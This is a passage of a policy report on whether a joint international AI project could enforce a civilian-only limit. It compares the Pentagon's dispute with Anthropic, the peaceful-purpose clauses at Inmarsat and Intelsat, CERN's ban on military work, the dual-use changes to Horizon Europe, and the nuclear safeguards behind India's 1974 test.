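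The administration has been divided. In early September the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that Anthropic was "back on the right side". Curi (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the next day Michael insisted the company was still a designated risk. Lin cites news reports from April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use Mythos.

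### Replacing Claude

Claude had been the main AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks and was part of the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the programme that Google's employees had protested against. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the Pentagon began testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in early March, days after the break with Anthropic. The Pentagon asked 25 heavy users which model they preferred. The tests continued through the spring, and in early June it was still unclear which model would replace Claude or how long the change would take.

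Unlike Meta in the ChatBIT case, Anthropic therefore had a product that its military customer would miss. The Pentagon wanted up to six more months of service from Anthropic even while calling it a security risk. But six months is a short time, and the Pentagon chose that deadline knowing it had three other American suppliers. It could also keep using the copies of Claude it already had, which Anthropic could not disable.

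The dispute was potentially much more expensive for Anthropic. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it half to all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the designation. Anthropic was willing to bear this risk, so it met the last of the four conditions for an enforceable limit, a supplier prepared to withhold its product. But it could not stop the Pentagon from getting a similar product elsewhere.

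The outcome is odd for anyone who favours civilian-only limits, because the Pentagon's ban on its own use of Claude is broader than anything Anthropic requested, yet the armed forces have not given up any kind of AI work. Their next supplier may also impose fewer restrictions than Anthropic did.

### When the largest funder is also the largest military user

Suppose the United States paid for half of a joint project and hosted most of its computers, and its armed forces were the project's largest potential military user. The Pentagon could ask the other members to change a civilian-only limit instead of breaking it in secret, and they would have to consider how the project would fare without American money.

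The supplier would be in a weaker position than Anthropic in some ways. Anthropic could sue as an American company with constitutional rights, and Lin's findings on free speech and fair procedure depended on those rights. Lin observed that foreign targets of supply chain laws often have no right to due process. A project based abroad might have no comparable claim, and one based in the United States would need its founding treaty to provide some other protection.

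The host government could also pressure the other members. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Lawfare, Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. The shutdown was temporary and unrelated to any limit on military use. But a joint project's foreign members could lose access to a hosted model just as suddenly, and they would know this when they voted on an American request to relax the rules.

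The Pentagon's preferred wording, "all lawful uses", would create a further problem in an international project. The phrase is fairly definite within one country, where one set of courts can interpret it, but a project with twenty members would have to decide whose law applied. If each member followed its own law, any government could permit a military use by legislating for it, and the phrase would most restrict the members with the strictest laws.

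The Pentagon's case against Anthropic arguably would not apply to a joint project. Hegseth objected to unelected executives limiting what an elected government could lawfully do. If the limits were part of an international agreement, the government itself would have accepted them, with the Senate's consent if the agreement were a formal treaty. American forces already follow restrictions of this kind, such as the ban on chemical weapons.

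That argument resolves the objection of principle but not the practical one. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's two restrictions while Claude was one useful tool among several, but demanded their removal when it was planning to give its whole staff commercial AI. A government might likewise accept a civilian-only limit early in a joint project, when the project's models were no better than those on the market, then find the limit intolerable once the project was ahead. A civilian-only limit would also be much stricter than Anthropic's restrictions, since it would rule out the planning, intelligence and cyber work that Anthropic willingly supported.

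### American and Chinese pressure compared

Chinese companies have a standing legal duty to support national defence, while the Pentagon normally has to bargain with American ones. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic but instead chose measures designed to exclude the company rather than take its model.

Anthropic could also resist the government in ways that would be very difficult for a Chinese developer. It refused in public, sued the government twice and won one of the cases. Retired senior officers, former judges and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting it, while only one brief supported the government in the D.C. Circuit. No Chinese AI company is publicly known to have refused the PLA a use of its model and then sued the state over the consequences.

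For the other members of a joint project, the most useful difference between the US and China would be that they could find out more about the military's dealings with US developers. Lin's 59-page ruling quotes officials' private emails and internal memos, and anyone abroad can read it. If the Pentagon pressed an American laboratory to hand over a shared model, a lawsuit, a resignation or a newspaper report would have a fair chance of revealing it. The PLA's tenders seldom show how a company responded to an officer's request.

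Publicity alone would not keep the military from using the model. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war. The other members of a joint project would have more at stake than one company's revenue, but an American court might still defer to the Pentagon in the same way.

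## Peaceful-purpose clauses at Inmarsat and Intelsat

Intelsat and Inmarsat were international organisations that offered a general-purpose technology to governments with armed forces, as a joint AI project would. They owned communications satellites that carried telephone calls, telex messages and data. Their founding treaties limited military use, and both had armed forces among their users. They sold access to their satellites but never handed them over, whereas Meta let users download the Llama models themselves.

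### Who owned the satellites and who voted

The United States and a group of allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to build a worldwide satellite network for telephone and television. Hadshar's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every inhabited continent by 1969. Each member state either invested in the system itself or named a telecommunications company to do so. The American investor was COMSAT, which Congress had created for the purpose. Each member's share of the vote depended on its use of the system, so the United States started with 60.1 per cent. A permanent treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), took effect in 1973 and capped any one member's share of the board's vote at 40 per cent.

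Inmarsat provided a similar service to ships, and later to aircraft and land vehicles. Its treaty, the *Convention on the International Maritime Satellite Organization* (1976), came into force in July 1979. By 1995 Inmarsat had 79 member states and more than 50,000 terminals in use, according to *Recent Developments at Inmarsat* by its general counsel, Auckenthaler (1995). Private companies held about 60 per cent of the investment.

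Both organisations had an assembly in which each state had one vote and substantive decisions needed a two-thirds majority. A smaller board, with votes weighted by investment, had day-to-day control. At Inmarsat, substantive decisions needed two thirds of the board's weighted votes, so an investor at the usual cap of 25 per cent could block one with partners holding a little over 8 per cent. At Intelsat, even an investor with 40 per cent needed three other board members to join it in blocking a decision, because the board could override the weighted vote if all but three members agreed.

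### What the two treaties forbade

Article 3(3) of the Inmarsat convention reads in full, "The Organization shall act exclusively for peaceful purposes." The convention does not define "peaceful", and the clause binds the organisation, not its customers. Article 1(f) defines a ship as "a vessel of any type", including submersibles, with no exception for warships. Article 7(1) opens the satellites to the ships of all nations and forbids discrimination by nationality. A navy could therefore argue that it was entitled to the service unless providing it would itself be a non-peaceful act by Inmarsat. Article 12(1)(b) made the Assembly responsible for ensuring that Inmarsat's activities were consistent with the convention and with the principles of the United Nations Charter.

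The Intelsat agreement is more precise because it divides services into two classes. Public services, in Article I(k), include telephone, telex, fax, data and television, and leased circuits for any of them. Specialised services, in Article I(l), include radio navigation, weather observation, space research and surveys of the earth's resources. Article III(d) allows specialised services on Intelsat's satellites "other than for military purposes", and Article III(e)(iii) repeats those words for any separate satellites Intelsat might supply. The paragraphs on public services contain no such exclusion, so an army could presumably lease a telephone circuit like any other customer.

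The American government took that view. Anderson and Dooley, in *Information Operations in the Space Law Arena*, a chapter in a US Naval War College volume, report that the Pentagon had used Intelsat from its beginning. The Pentagon's communications agency concluded that every service Intelsat then offered was a public one, which would mean that the military exclusion applied only to services Intelsat did not sell. In 1989 a COMSAT lawyer wrote that, apart from the limit on specialised services, nothing in the agreement "prohibits or discourages" its use for American national security or intelligence. COMSAT had a commercial interest in that reading, but the agreement's wording supports it.

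The exclusion was never tested, but it would have been easy to enforce because Article III(f) required the Assembly to authorise specialised services at the planning stage. An air force that wanted its own weather satellite from Intelsat would have had to ask the other members first, whereas a colonel could make a telephone call without their permission.

### Non-military or non-aggressive

Lawyers have read "peaceful purposes" to mean either non-military, which bars armed forces from using the system at all, or non-aggressive, which lets them use it for anything international law permits, including self-defence.

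The dispute came from space law more broadly. During the drafting of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, delegates from India, Iran, Austria, Japan, Brazil and Mexico proposed demilitarising outer space completely. According to Anderson and Dooley, the United States and the Soviet Union both rejected the proposals. The treaty reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies for exclusively peaceful purposes but does not expressly do the same for orbits around the Earth.

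Supporters of the non-military reading point to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which also allows only "peaceful purposes" and keeps armies from operating on the continent. But that treaty also prohibits "any measures of a military nature", which suggests that its drafters did not think the word "peaceful" was enough to rule out military activity. The American side can also cite the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, which reserves the high seas for peaceful purposes, yet nobody has tried to remove warships from them.

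Anderson and Dooley apply the non-aggressive reading to Inmarsat. They argue that "peaceful" should permit whatever the UN Charter permits, including self-defence and force authorised by the Security Council, because the Assembly had to keep Inmarsat's activities consistent with the Charter. This conclusion does not quite follow. If Article 3(3) required only respect for the Charter, it would add almost nothing to Article 12(1)(b), which already required that. A treaty can also hold an organisation to a stricter standard than applies to its member states.

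### From the Falklands to the Gulf War

Britain used Inmarsat during the Falklands War of 1982, three years after the convention came into force. According to Hansard (1982), the record of parliamentary proceedings, the member of parliament Tam Dalyell asked that October how the naval task force had sent pictures home. The defence minister Peter Blaker replied that still pictures had gone through "the Inmarsat commercial satellite" once the liner Canberra had brought the necessary equipment to the South Atlantic. A television link through military satellites was impossible because the ships were at the edge of the available satellite's coverage and the armed forces needed the capacity for operations.

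Sending photographs is a minor military use, and these were probably meant for the press. But a fleet at war was using a system whose owner had to act exclusively for peaceful purposes, and the minister mentioned no objection from Inmarsat in the answer.

Inmarsat set out its interpretation of the convention in guidelines dated 29 March 1988, after consulting twelve governments, including those of Britain, Argentina and the United States. Auckenthaler says the rule barred a ship involved in armed conflict from using the system except for distress and safety calls and other humanitarian purposes. Anderson and Dooley describe a broader rule, under which military use in general was incompatible with the convention. Auckenthaler's version is probably the better guide, since interpreting the convention was part of the general counsel's job. That version would have let a warship make ordinary calls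 in peacetime.

The rule fitted the 1991 Gulf War badly. In November 1990 the Security Council authorised states to use "all necessary means" to get Iraq out of Kuwait. Under the 1988 guidelines, a coalition warship in the fighting could have used Inmarsat to call for rescue but not to arrange a fuel delivery. Inmarsat, which had a duty to respect the UN Charter, would have refused ordinary service to a force acting with the UN's approval.

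By 1995 Inmarsat had changed its position. Its special counsel, Wolf von Noorden, wrote a legal memorandum in June 1994 and then an article for the *Journal of Space Law*, "INMARSAT Use by Armed Forces: A Question of Treaty Interpretation". Under the new reading, peacekeeping and "peace-making" forces acting under the auspices of the Security Council could use the system even while fighting. Auckenthaler does not connect the change to the Gulf War. "Under the auspices" is a loose phrase, because the Gulf War coalition had the Council's authorisation but American rather than UN commanders directed most of its forces.

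The practical differences are clearer if each reading is applied to particular cases, whatever its date.

| Use | Inmarsat's 1988 reading | Inmarsat's 1995 reading | Non-aggressive reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress call from any ship | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ordinary call from a warship in peacetime | Allowed, on Auckenthaler's account | Allowed | Allowed |
| Press photographs from the British task force, 1982 | Forbidden | Apparently forbidden, since Britain relied on self-defence | Allowed, if Britain's claim of self-defence was sound |
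| Supply call from a coalition warship, 1991 | Forbidden | Allowed, if authorisation counts as "auspices" | Allowed |
| Supply call from an invading fleet | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

### Who decided, and whether anyone lost service

No court or arbitrator is known to have chosen between these readings. Inmarsat's lawyers wrote both readings and consulted governments, including some with large navies. IT Law Wiki's *International Maritime Satellite Corporation*, a weak source, attributes the later reading to the member nations and Inmarsat's staff.

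Reinterpreting Article 3(3) required no ratification, so it was far faster than a formal amendment would have been. Members took four years to ratify the amendment that let Inmarsat serve aircraft, and after more than six years they had still not finished ratifying the one for land vehicles. A treaty can therefore protect a civilian-only limit from the kind of quick withdrawal that Google made in 2025, but only if the limit is too clear for lawyers to relax by reinterpreting it.

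Neither Auckenthaler nor Anderson and Dooley mention a case in which Inmarsat or Intelsat refused service to an armed force or cut one off. Perhaps navies followed the guidelines, as the Pentagon apparently followed Anthropic's two restrictions, but it is at least as likely that nobody checked. Inmarsat's investors competed to sell its services, so a company that questioned a navy about its calls could expect to lose the business. An operator would also have learned little from encrypted calls, because it can tell which terminal is transmitting but not whether the traffic concerns an injured sailor or a missile strike.

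### What happened to the clauses at privatisation

On 15 April 1999 Inmarsat's business passed to a private company, and a small intergovernmental body remained to oversee the company's public duties. The company's founding document required it to "have due regard" to certain principles, including peaceful purposes. COMSAT's lawyers took this to mean only that the company had to consider those principles.

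A separate agreement between the company and the intergovernmental body had stricter wording, repeating that the company "shall act exclusively for peaceful purposes". But Anderson and Dooley report that the Assembly regarded these words as political and saw no mechanism for enforcing them. COMSAT's general counsel wrote on the day of the transfer that the company "envisions no circumstances" in which the principle would justify denying service to the Pentagon. COMSAT had an interest in this opinion because it wanted the Pentagon's business, but the opinion agreed with the Assembly's view that nobody could enforce the clause.

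Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001, after regional satellites and fibre-optic cables took much of its business. ITSO, an intergovernmental body, remained to hold the company to "Core Principles" on worldwide coverage and non-discriminatory access, and the access principle, if anything, helps military customers.

ITSO's members also kept some leverage over the company. A treaty change in force since January 2017 applies if the company gives up the radio frequencies it inherited, misuses them or goes bankrupt. Governments may then reassign the frequencies only to operators that sign an agreement with ITSO. A privatised supplier can thus remain answerable to its former owners if they control something it needs. ITSO's members used that power to protect coverage for poorer countries and remote places, but Inmarsat's peaceful-purposes clause had no comparable support.

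### How far the comparison with AI holds

Inmarsat had much the same kind of control as a company offering hosted access to a model. It kept the satellites, and its Council set the rules for approving the terminals that connected to them. It could in principle have barred a terminal that broke the rules, leaving the user with a useless antenna. For most of its life as an intergovernmental organisation, it also ran the only global satellite system for mobile users. It therefore met the third condition for an enforceable limit, the ability to withhold something the user needs, better than Meta or Anthropic did. It fell short on the first and fourth conditions, because "peaceful" had no agreed meaning and there is no sign that Inmarsat wanted to turn a navy away. A joint project that hosted its model could fail for the same reasons.

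The stakes were lower for satellites, however, so the precedent is less discouraging. According to an American military manual quoted by IT Law Wiki, Inmarsat lacks the jamming resistance that tactical use requires. The major powers had their own military satellites, and Article 8(5) of the convention exempted separate national security systems from the duty to notify Inmarsat. Members could tolerate a loose reading of the peaceful-purpose clause because the service gave a rival's navy little that it could not get elsewhere. Governments might police a shared AI model more carefully if it gave armies a real advantage, but their own defence ministries would also want it more.

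The host of an AI model would also have better evidence of how its service is used than a satellite operator, because a model cannot answer an encrypted question. A model might write a military supply plan, whereas a satellite only relays one that an officer has written. A project whose model wrote such a plan could hardly present itself as a neutral carrier.

AI is also harder to control than a satellite link, which nobody can copy or retrain for a new purpose. When a satellite operator ends the service, the user keeps only the messages already sent, whereas a laboratory cut off from a hosted model keeps whatever it has distilled from it. Intelsat's sharing of technology is a closer parallel to AI than its telephone service. According to Hadshar, who proposes Intelsat as a model for an international AI project, early members got free access to its inventions and technical data. They could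 keep what they learned even if they later left.

A joint project could adopt a limit based on Intelsat's two classes of service. It could let any government department, including the defence ministry, use the standard hosted model, but refuse to fine-tune military versions or connect the model to weapons. This limit would be narrower than a civilian-only rule. It would also be easier to enforce, because the other members could see whether the project's own engineers were doing such work, much as Intelsat's Assembly would have seen a request for a military weather satellite. The limit would work only while the project kept the weights and did all the fine-tuning itself.

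## Civil-only research rules at CERN and in the EU's Horizon programmes

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has refused to do military work itself since twelve states founded it in the early 1950s. The European Union adopted a similar rule for its main research programme, Horizon Europe, but has been relaxing it since 2025.

### What CERN's convention forbids

Under Article II of the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research*, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its experimental and theoretical results or otherwise make them generally available.

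Both duties bind the organisation. CERN may not design a weapon, but Article II does not stop a member state's weapons laboratory from reading a CERN paper and using what it learns. The World Wide Web began at CERN as a way for physicists to share information, and CERN put the software in the public domain in 1993. Armed forces now use the web, and the PLA posts its tenders there, without any breach of the convention.

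On paper, CERN's cooperation agreements with institutes in non-member countries are stricter than Article II is for member states. John Ellis, a physicist at King's College London, describes them in his section of *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025). The institutes may use the results only for non-military purposes, and the agreements for individual experiments have similar wording. Ellis admits that CERN can hardly monitor whether all of its roughly 12,000 outside scientists respect its peaceful mission.

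CERN has extended its civil-only rule to AI through general principles that limit the use of AI to non-military purposes. These principles cover a physicist who uses a language model to sort particle collisions, but not an army that downloads software CERN has published.

### How CERN applies the rule

Ellis says that, to his knowledge, CERN has always applied the ban strictly. He once accompanied a director-general to a meeting about collaborating with a foreign research group, and the meeting ended early after the group mentioned its work on military lasers. In another case, CERN checked the background of an institute that had approached it, found that the institute worked on ballistic missiles and dropped the idea.

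Some of CERN's partners do military research elsewhere on the same campus. CERN accepts them if a fence separates the military groups from the civilian ones, and it works only with the civilian groups. A fence is a crude test, but it is easy to check. A joint AI project would find it much harder to separate the two groups inside a ministry where civilian and military staff use the same network.

These stories come from one physicist, who leaves out the names, and the paper is advocacy by members of the Science4Peace Forum, which campaigns to keep public research civilian. Still, CERN could enforce a rule of this kind. The rule covers CERN's own work and its choice of partners, which CERN knows about. The partners want to use accelerators that they cannot copy, and CERN can do without any one of them. The rule therefore meets all four conditions for an enforceable limit, but only because it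 doesn't cover what members do at home.

### Dubna and the German civil clauses

The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) at Dubna, north of Moscow, was the Soviet bloc's counterpart to CERN. According to Altmann and colleagues, JINR declares that people may use its results only for "peaceful purposes" and for the good of all humanity. This rule is closer to a civilian-only limit on a shared model, because it concerns what people do with the results. It is also much harder to enforce, because JINR would have to follow each result after releasing it and because "peaceful" is ambiguous. Inmarsat's lawyers read the word in two ways. The paper gives no example of anyone enforcing JINR's rule.

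In Germany, more than 70 universities and research institutions have adopted "civil clauses", which commit them to research for civilian and peaceful purposes. The first dates from 1946, when the occupying powers banned military research at the Technical University of Berlin, which had helped develop the V-2 rocket. The university reaffirmed the ban in 1991. Many later clauses came from long debates among staff and students, and at Frankfurt the students voted on theirs.

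Altmann and colleagues want universities to keep these clauses. They argue that the clauses make military research harder, though they concede that a clause cannot prevent civilian research from having military relevance. The clauses can have this effect only if governments allow them to stand. In 2024 Bavaria passed a law that bans civil clauses and pushes its universities to cooperate with the army. The parties forming Germany's new government agreed in 2025 to remove obstacles to dual-use research. A committee of two leading German research bodies has suggested that some clauses may violate the constitution's guarantee of freedom of research.

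The management of DESY, a large physics laboratory in Hamburg, asked in June 2024 whether its own civil-only rule was still appropriate. Opponents at the laboratory soon started a petition. CERN's managers could not change Article II themselves, because every member state must accept any amendment in writing.

### The civil-applications test in Horizon Europe

Horizon Europe runs from 2021 to 2027 and pays for research by universities, institutes and companies. Article 7(1) of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/695* (2021), which set up the programme, requires this research to focus exclusively on civil applications. The European Commission's *Explanatory note on exclusive focus on civil applications* sets out the same requirement for the previous programme, Horizon 2020. In 2018, the Commission proposed that Horizon Europe focus on civil applications, but not exclusively.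 Parliament and the member states, acting through the Council, made the focus exclusive.

The EU created the European Defence Fund for military research at the same time, so the civil-only rule mainly determined which budget would fund which project.

Applicants largely screen themselves. *Is developing materials for defence purposes an eligible topic for MSCA* (2024), a blog post for applicants, quotes the standard form, in which they declare that their proposal has "an exclusive focus on civil applications" and that they will comply with export law if it involves dual-use items. The European Commission's *Guidance note — Research with an exclusive focus on civil applications* (2021) states that the programme cannot fund research "intended to be used in military applications".

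The test is therefore the project's aim. *Dual use in Horizon Europe*, a set of slides explaining the rule, says that even defence companies and military organisations can take part if the research is exclusively civil. Its example is augmented-reality glasses that show rescue workers hazards they cannot otherwise see. Soldiers searching a damaged building might want the same glasses, but the project still qualifies because its purpose is to rescue civilians. The participants own what they develop, so a company could later sell a version to an army without having lied on the form.

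This is a reasonable way to award grants, since the Commission can judge a written plan before it pays. It would work less well for a shared AI model, because a member could truthfully declare a civilian aim at the start and then put the model to a new use a year later.

There is some evidence that civil money has helped arms companies. Altmann and colleagues cite Spanish press investigations which found that research under Horizon Europe and the European Defence Fund had in some cases benefited Israeli weapons firms. But the paper does not separate the two sources of money, and the defence fund never had a civil-only rule.

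### How the EU began to relax the rule

In January 2024 the Commission published a white paper with three options for dual-use research: improve the existing arrangement, drop the civil-only rule in selected parts of the next programme, or create a separate fund for dual-use work. The association of German university heads objected that money might move away from civilian research. An expert group advising the Commission later urged it to adopt "dual use by design", according to SwissCore's *Future R&I Programmes*.

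On 16 July 2025 the Commission proposed a €175 billion Horizon programme for 2028 to 2034. It had earlier suggested exempting only the European Innovation Council (EIC), which funds young technology companies, from the civil-only rule. The day after the proposal, the research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, confirmed that dual-use projects would be eligible across the programme (Science|Business, *Plan to fund defence-linked research risks damaging openness, academic autonomy and simplification*).

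René Repasi, a Socialist member of the European Parliament, warned that dual-use projects would bring secrecy, paperwork and limits on researchers from outside the EU. Science|Business' *Parliament divided over dual use* adds that Christian Ehler, a conservative member, had similar worries. Both are influential because Parliament put Ehler in charge of the main regulation and Repasi in charge of the accompanying decision. National research ministers were more favourable, and on 30 September they accepted dual-use projects with conditions, according to Agence Europe's *European ministers in favour of implementing dual-use projects in Horizon Europe programme*.

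The EU then changed the current programme rather than wait for 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (2025), dated 19 December, made a "targeted exception" to Article 7(1) for the EIC Accelerator, a scheme for start-ups and smaller companies. Most of the scheme may now support projects with potential military uses if they also advance a civilian use. Its branch for larger investments may support critical defence technologies outright. The regulation cites Russia's war against Ukraine and the difficulty small defence companies have in raising money as reasons for the change. EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 100m defence scale up call* (2026) reports that the EU opened a €100 million call for growing defence companies in June 2026.

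The member states agreed most of their position on the next programme that same month. The Council of the EU's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026) lists "dual-use by design" among the principles for the whole programme and lets the EIC support defence-focused projects up to a budget cap. Austria is constitutionally neutral but backed opening the programme to research with both civil and military applications, according to the Council of the EU's *Statement by the Republic of Austria* (2026).

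| Part of Horizon Europe | Original rule, 2021 | Since December 2025 | Council's position for 2028–2034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grants outside the EIC | Civil only | Civil only | Dual use allowed |
| Most EIC Accelerator support | Civil only | Dual use allowed if it advances a civilian use | Dual use allowed |
| Defence-focused projects in the EIC | Excluded | Allowed in the branch for larger investments | Allowed up to a budget cap |

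In its analysis of the Council's position, the European University Association (EUA, 2026) objects that the new principle puts the programme's civil character at risk. It would prefer to confine dual-use research to clearly marked calls with strong safeguards, and it opposes defence-only projects in the EIC.

On 10 November 2026, Parliament's industry and research committee adopted a position on the main regulation by 67 votes to 1, with 18 abstentions, and asked for a budget of €200 billion. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026) describes the committee's plans for funding and expert advice but does not mention dual use. The full Parliament still had to approve the position, and talks with the Council could not start until member states had completed their own mandate, including the overall level of funding. Later that month,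 the European Science-Media Hub's *Europe's dual-use challenge* (2026) previewed a study suggesting that the next EU budget prioritise dual-use technologies.

The civil-only rule therefore still covers most of Horizon Europe in late 2026 but will probably not survive in its present form after 2027. It lasted while member states felt fairly safe and could pay for defence research elsewhere. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, they began to see civilian research as a resource their armed forces lacked. A joint AI project should expect the same pressure in a crisis, and its members would be voting on a technology that armies want more than most of what Horizon funds.

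### The military exemption in the EU's AI Act

EU governments had already kept military AI out of the EU's main law on the technology, the AI Act of 2024. Article 2(3) exempts systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether or not they have been modified and whatever kind of organisation is involved. The reasons given in the preamble are that national security remains each member state's responsibility and that international law is the better framework for military AI.

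The preamble also addresses systems that were first sold for civilian use and later adopted by an army. The Act does not apply to the army's use, even if the army has modified the system. It still applies to a supplier that sells one system for both civilian and military purposes. The Act therefore regulates the civilian market but does not stop a defence ministry from adapting a civilian model for its own use, which a civilian-only limit would have to prevent.

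The EU has common courts, a common budget and decades of experience supervising its members. If its governments would not accept even safety rules for military AI, they would probably be reluctant to let a new international body inspect their defence ministries. The exemption does not prove that they would reject a civilian-only limit on a shared model, since a state might refuse to let the EU regulate all its military AI and still agree to keep one shared model out of its army.

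The EU's shared computing is not reserved for civilians either. The European Parliament and Council wrote in the December 2025 regulation that AI gigafactories, the very large computing centres the EU plans to support, should become "key infrastructure" for rapidly expanding the power of AI in defence technologies. A European joint project that used these centres would share them with defence developers from the start.

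### What the civil-only rules achieved

Ellis credits the ban on military work with helping CERN become a global laboratory. CERN's visiting researchers come from more than 100 countries, and it has hosted teams from India and Pakistan, from Israel and Palestine, and from Iran and the United States. A government can more easily let its physicists work beside a rival's if neither side suspects the laboratory of building weapons.

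Some political disputes still limited this openness despite the rule. At the end of 2023, CERN's member states decided not to renew the cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus, which expired in 2024. CERN kept working with JINR, under restrictions. DESY, which also had a civil-only rule, banned joint publications with scientists at Russian institutions after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

The EU's new exception is better evidence that military work narrows membership. For defence technologies under the EIC, the December 2025 regulation admits only companies based in the EU, Ukraine or the few other European Economic Area countries that take part in Horizon. It also excludes companies controlled by other countries unless a government vouches for them. A Swiss company cannot take part, although Switzerland has joined Horizon Europe. Repasi had warned about such restrictions, and they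 came with the first defence funding.

Civil-only rules may also help with recruitment. Alexander Glazov, a physicist at DESY, writes in the paper by Altmann and others that many of his colleagues chose fundamental research because it was not military, and that some might leave if this changed, though he cites no survey. The protests at Google over Project Maven make the claim plausible for AI researchers too, although the leading AI companies have since taken military contracts and continued to hire.

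Glazov adds that a laboratory that does military research could become a lawful target in a war, and DESY is in the middle of Hamburg. Joint AI projects seldom have to consider this risk in peacetime, but it would also apply to a data centre that ran a shared model for several armies. Its host country might therefore support a civilian-only limit to protect its own citizens.

CERN's members give up very little for these benefits. Armies have no obvious use for the Higgs boson, which CERN's experiments discovered in 2012, and members that want to do military physics can do it in their own laboratories. France's atomic energy commission, for example, has a separate division for nuclear weapons. Members would give up much more by promising to keep a shared general-purpose AI model civilian-only, because their defence ministries could use it immediately.

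### Why a duty to publish would work against the limit

At CERN, Article II's ban on military work and its duty to publish support each other. A weapons laboratory cannot easily join a project that publishes everything, and Ellis calls the duty to publish another significant obstacle to working with military institutes. Publication also lets outsiders check what CERN has been doing, so its members don't need inspectors for reassurance.

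Proposed joint AI projects are often called a "CERN for AI", but the most important result of such a project would be a trained model. If the project had to publish its results, including the weights, any army could download them, whether or not its government had joined. The project would then be in the same position as Meta with Llama, probably with a better model. Turning a physics paper into a weapon usually takes years of engineering, whereas the ChatBIT team started with a finished model and only had to fine-tune it.

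The project could instead publish its scientific papers and safety tests but keep the weights private. This would do part of what publication does for CERN, particularly if the project also disclosed what its staff were working on, so that outsiders could see whether they were building military versions. Any member with enough chips could still use the papers to help train a similar model, and a fuller explanation of the training methods would make this easier.

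If the weights were kept secret, researchers who value open science might prefer to work elsewhere, and outsiders would have to rely more on trust that the project was civilian. The members would also be funding a model they could not take copies of. CERN has never had to ask this of its members, which are free to use everything it publishes.

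## Nuclear safeguards and the Indian test of 1974

An imported nuclear reactor can be used to make material for a bomb, so exporters have long asked for a promise of peaceful use. In the 1950s, some accepted that promise without a right to inspect. Exporters became much stricter after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor supplied by Canada.

### What India promised Canada and the United States

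In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with CIRUS, a research reactor at Trombay, near Bombay. The United States agreed to provide heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and lets a reactor run on natural uranium. CIRUS started up in 1960, according to the Wisconsin Project's *India Nuclear Milestones*.

A reactor turns some of its uranium fuel into plutonium. Engineers can separate the plutonium from the used fuel by chemical reprocessing, then put it into new fuel or a bomb. India began reprocessing fuel from the CIRUS reactor in 1964. Because reprocessing has civilian uses, India did not break any promise by doing this.

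The American contract of March 1960, quoted in a State Department (1970) telegram, reserved the heavy water for "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes". Canada put its own terms in a confidential letter to Indian prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru. Canadian diplomat Harry Williamson showed the letter to an American official, who summarised it in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960).

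India agreed to use plutonium from Canadian fuel only for peaceful purposes. Its own atomic energy commission would keep the records, inspect itself and count the fuel elements once a year. Canada could ask for a joint audit, but the two governments would write the report together. The audit would cover only plutonium from Canadian fuel. According to the letter, nobody could separate that plutonium from the rest, since the reactor would also burn Indian fuel. The American told Williamson that, in effect, Canada had no safeguards.

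Williamson privately disliked the terms too, but explained why Canada had accepted them. The original agreement contained no safeguards, and Canada was deeply committed to the reactor by the time it asked for some. If Canada had held out for better terms, India might have finished the reactor alone and loaded it with Indian fuel. The Canadians feared that the reactor would then fail and embarrass them.

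The American worried instead that if other countries heard about the letter, they might relax their own safeguards on reactors that run on natural uranium. American manufacturers would then strongly pressure Washington to relax its safeguards too. A joint AI project could face similar competition from developers of open-weight models, who require no inspections.

### Whether an explosion could be peaceful

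By 1970 American officials suspected that India might build a nuclear explosive and describe it as peaceful. The idea of a peaceful explosion was respectable at the time. The United States and the Soviet Union had both experimented with nuclear explosions for digging and mining, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect that year, promised to share any benefits. India considered the treaty discriminatory, so it had refused to sign.

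The State Department held that any nuclear explosive could serve as a weapon, so developing one amounted to developing weapons. In November 1970 the United States warned India that using plutonium from CIRUS in an explosive would break the heavy-water contract. Indian officials insisted that they could use the plutonium for a peaceful explosion, according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s*. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, also warned India not to use Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device.

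India carried out its test at eight in the morning on 18 May 1974, more than 100 metres underground. Two hours later its foreign secretary, Kewal Singh, informed David Schneider, who was running the US embassy while the ambassador was away. Schneider's report, *Telegram 6591 From the Embassy in India to the Department of State* (1974), records Singh as saying that India wanted to keep up with mining and earth-moving technology and remained opposed to military use. Schneider replied that the United States did not believe anyone could tell a peaceful explosion from a military one.

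In a second cable that day, *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974), Schneider reviewed India's earlier statements on nuclear policy and wrote, "We find no dissimulation here." Indian officials had said they were studying peaceful explosions but had not said what they would do next.

The Americans were right about the physics, but the contract did not mention explosives, so India could answer that its suppliers had added the condition ten years after the sale. The suppliers had known since 1970 that India interpreted the promise differently, but they had neither settled the question nor obtained a right to inspect.

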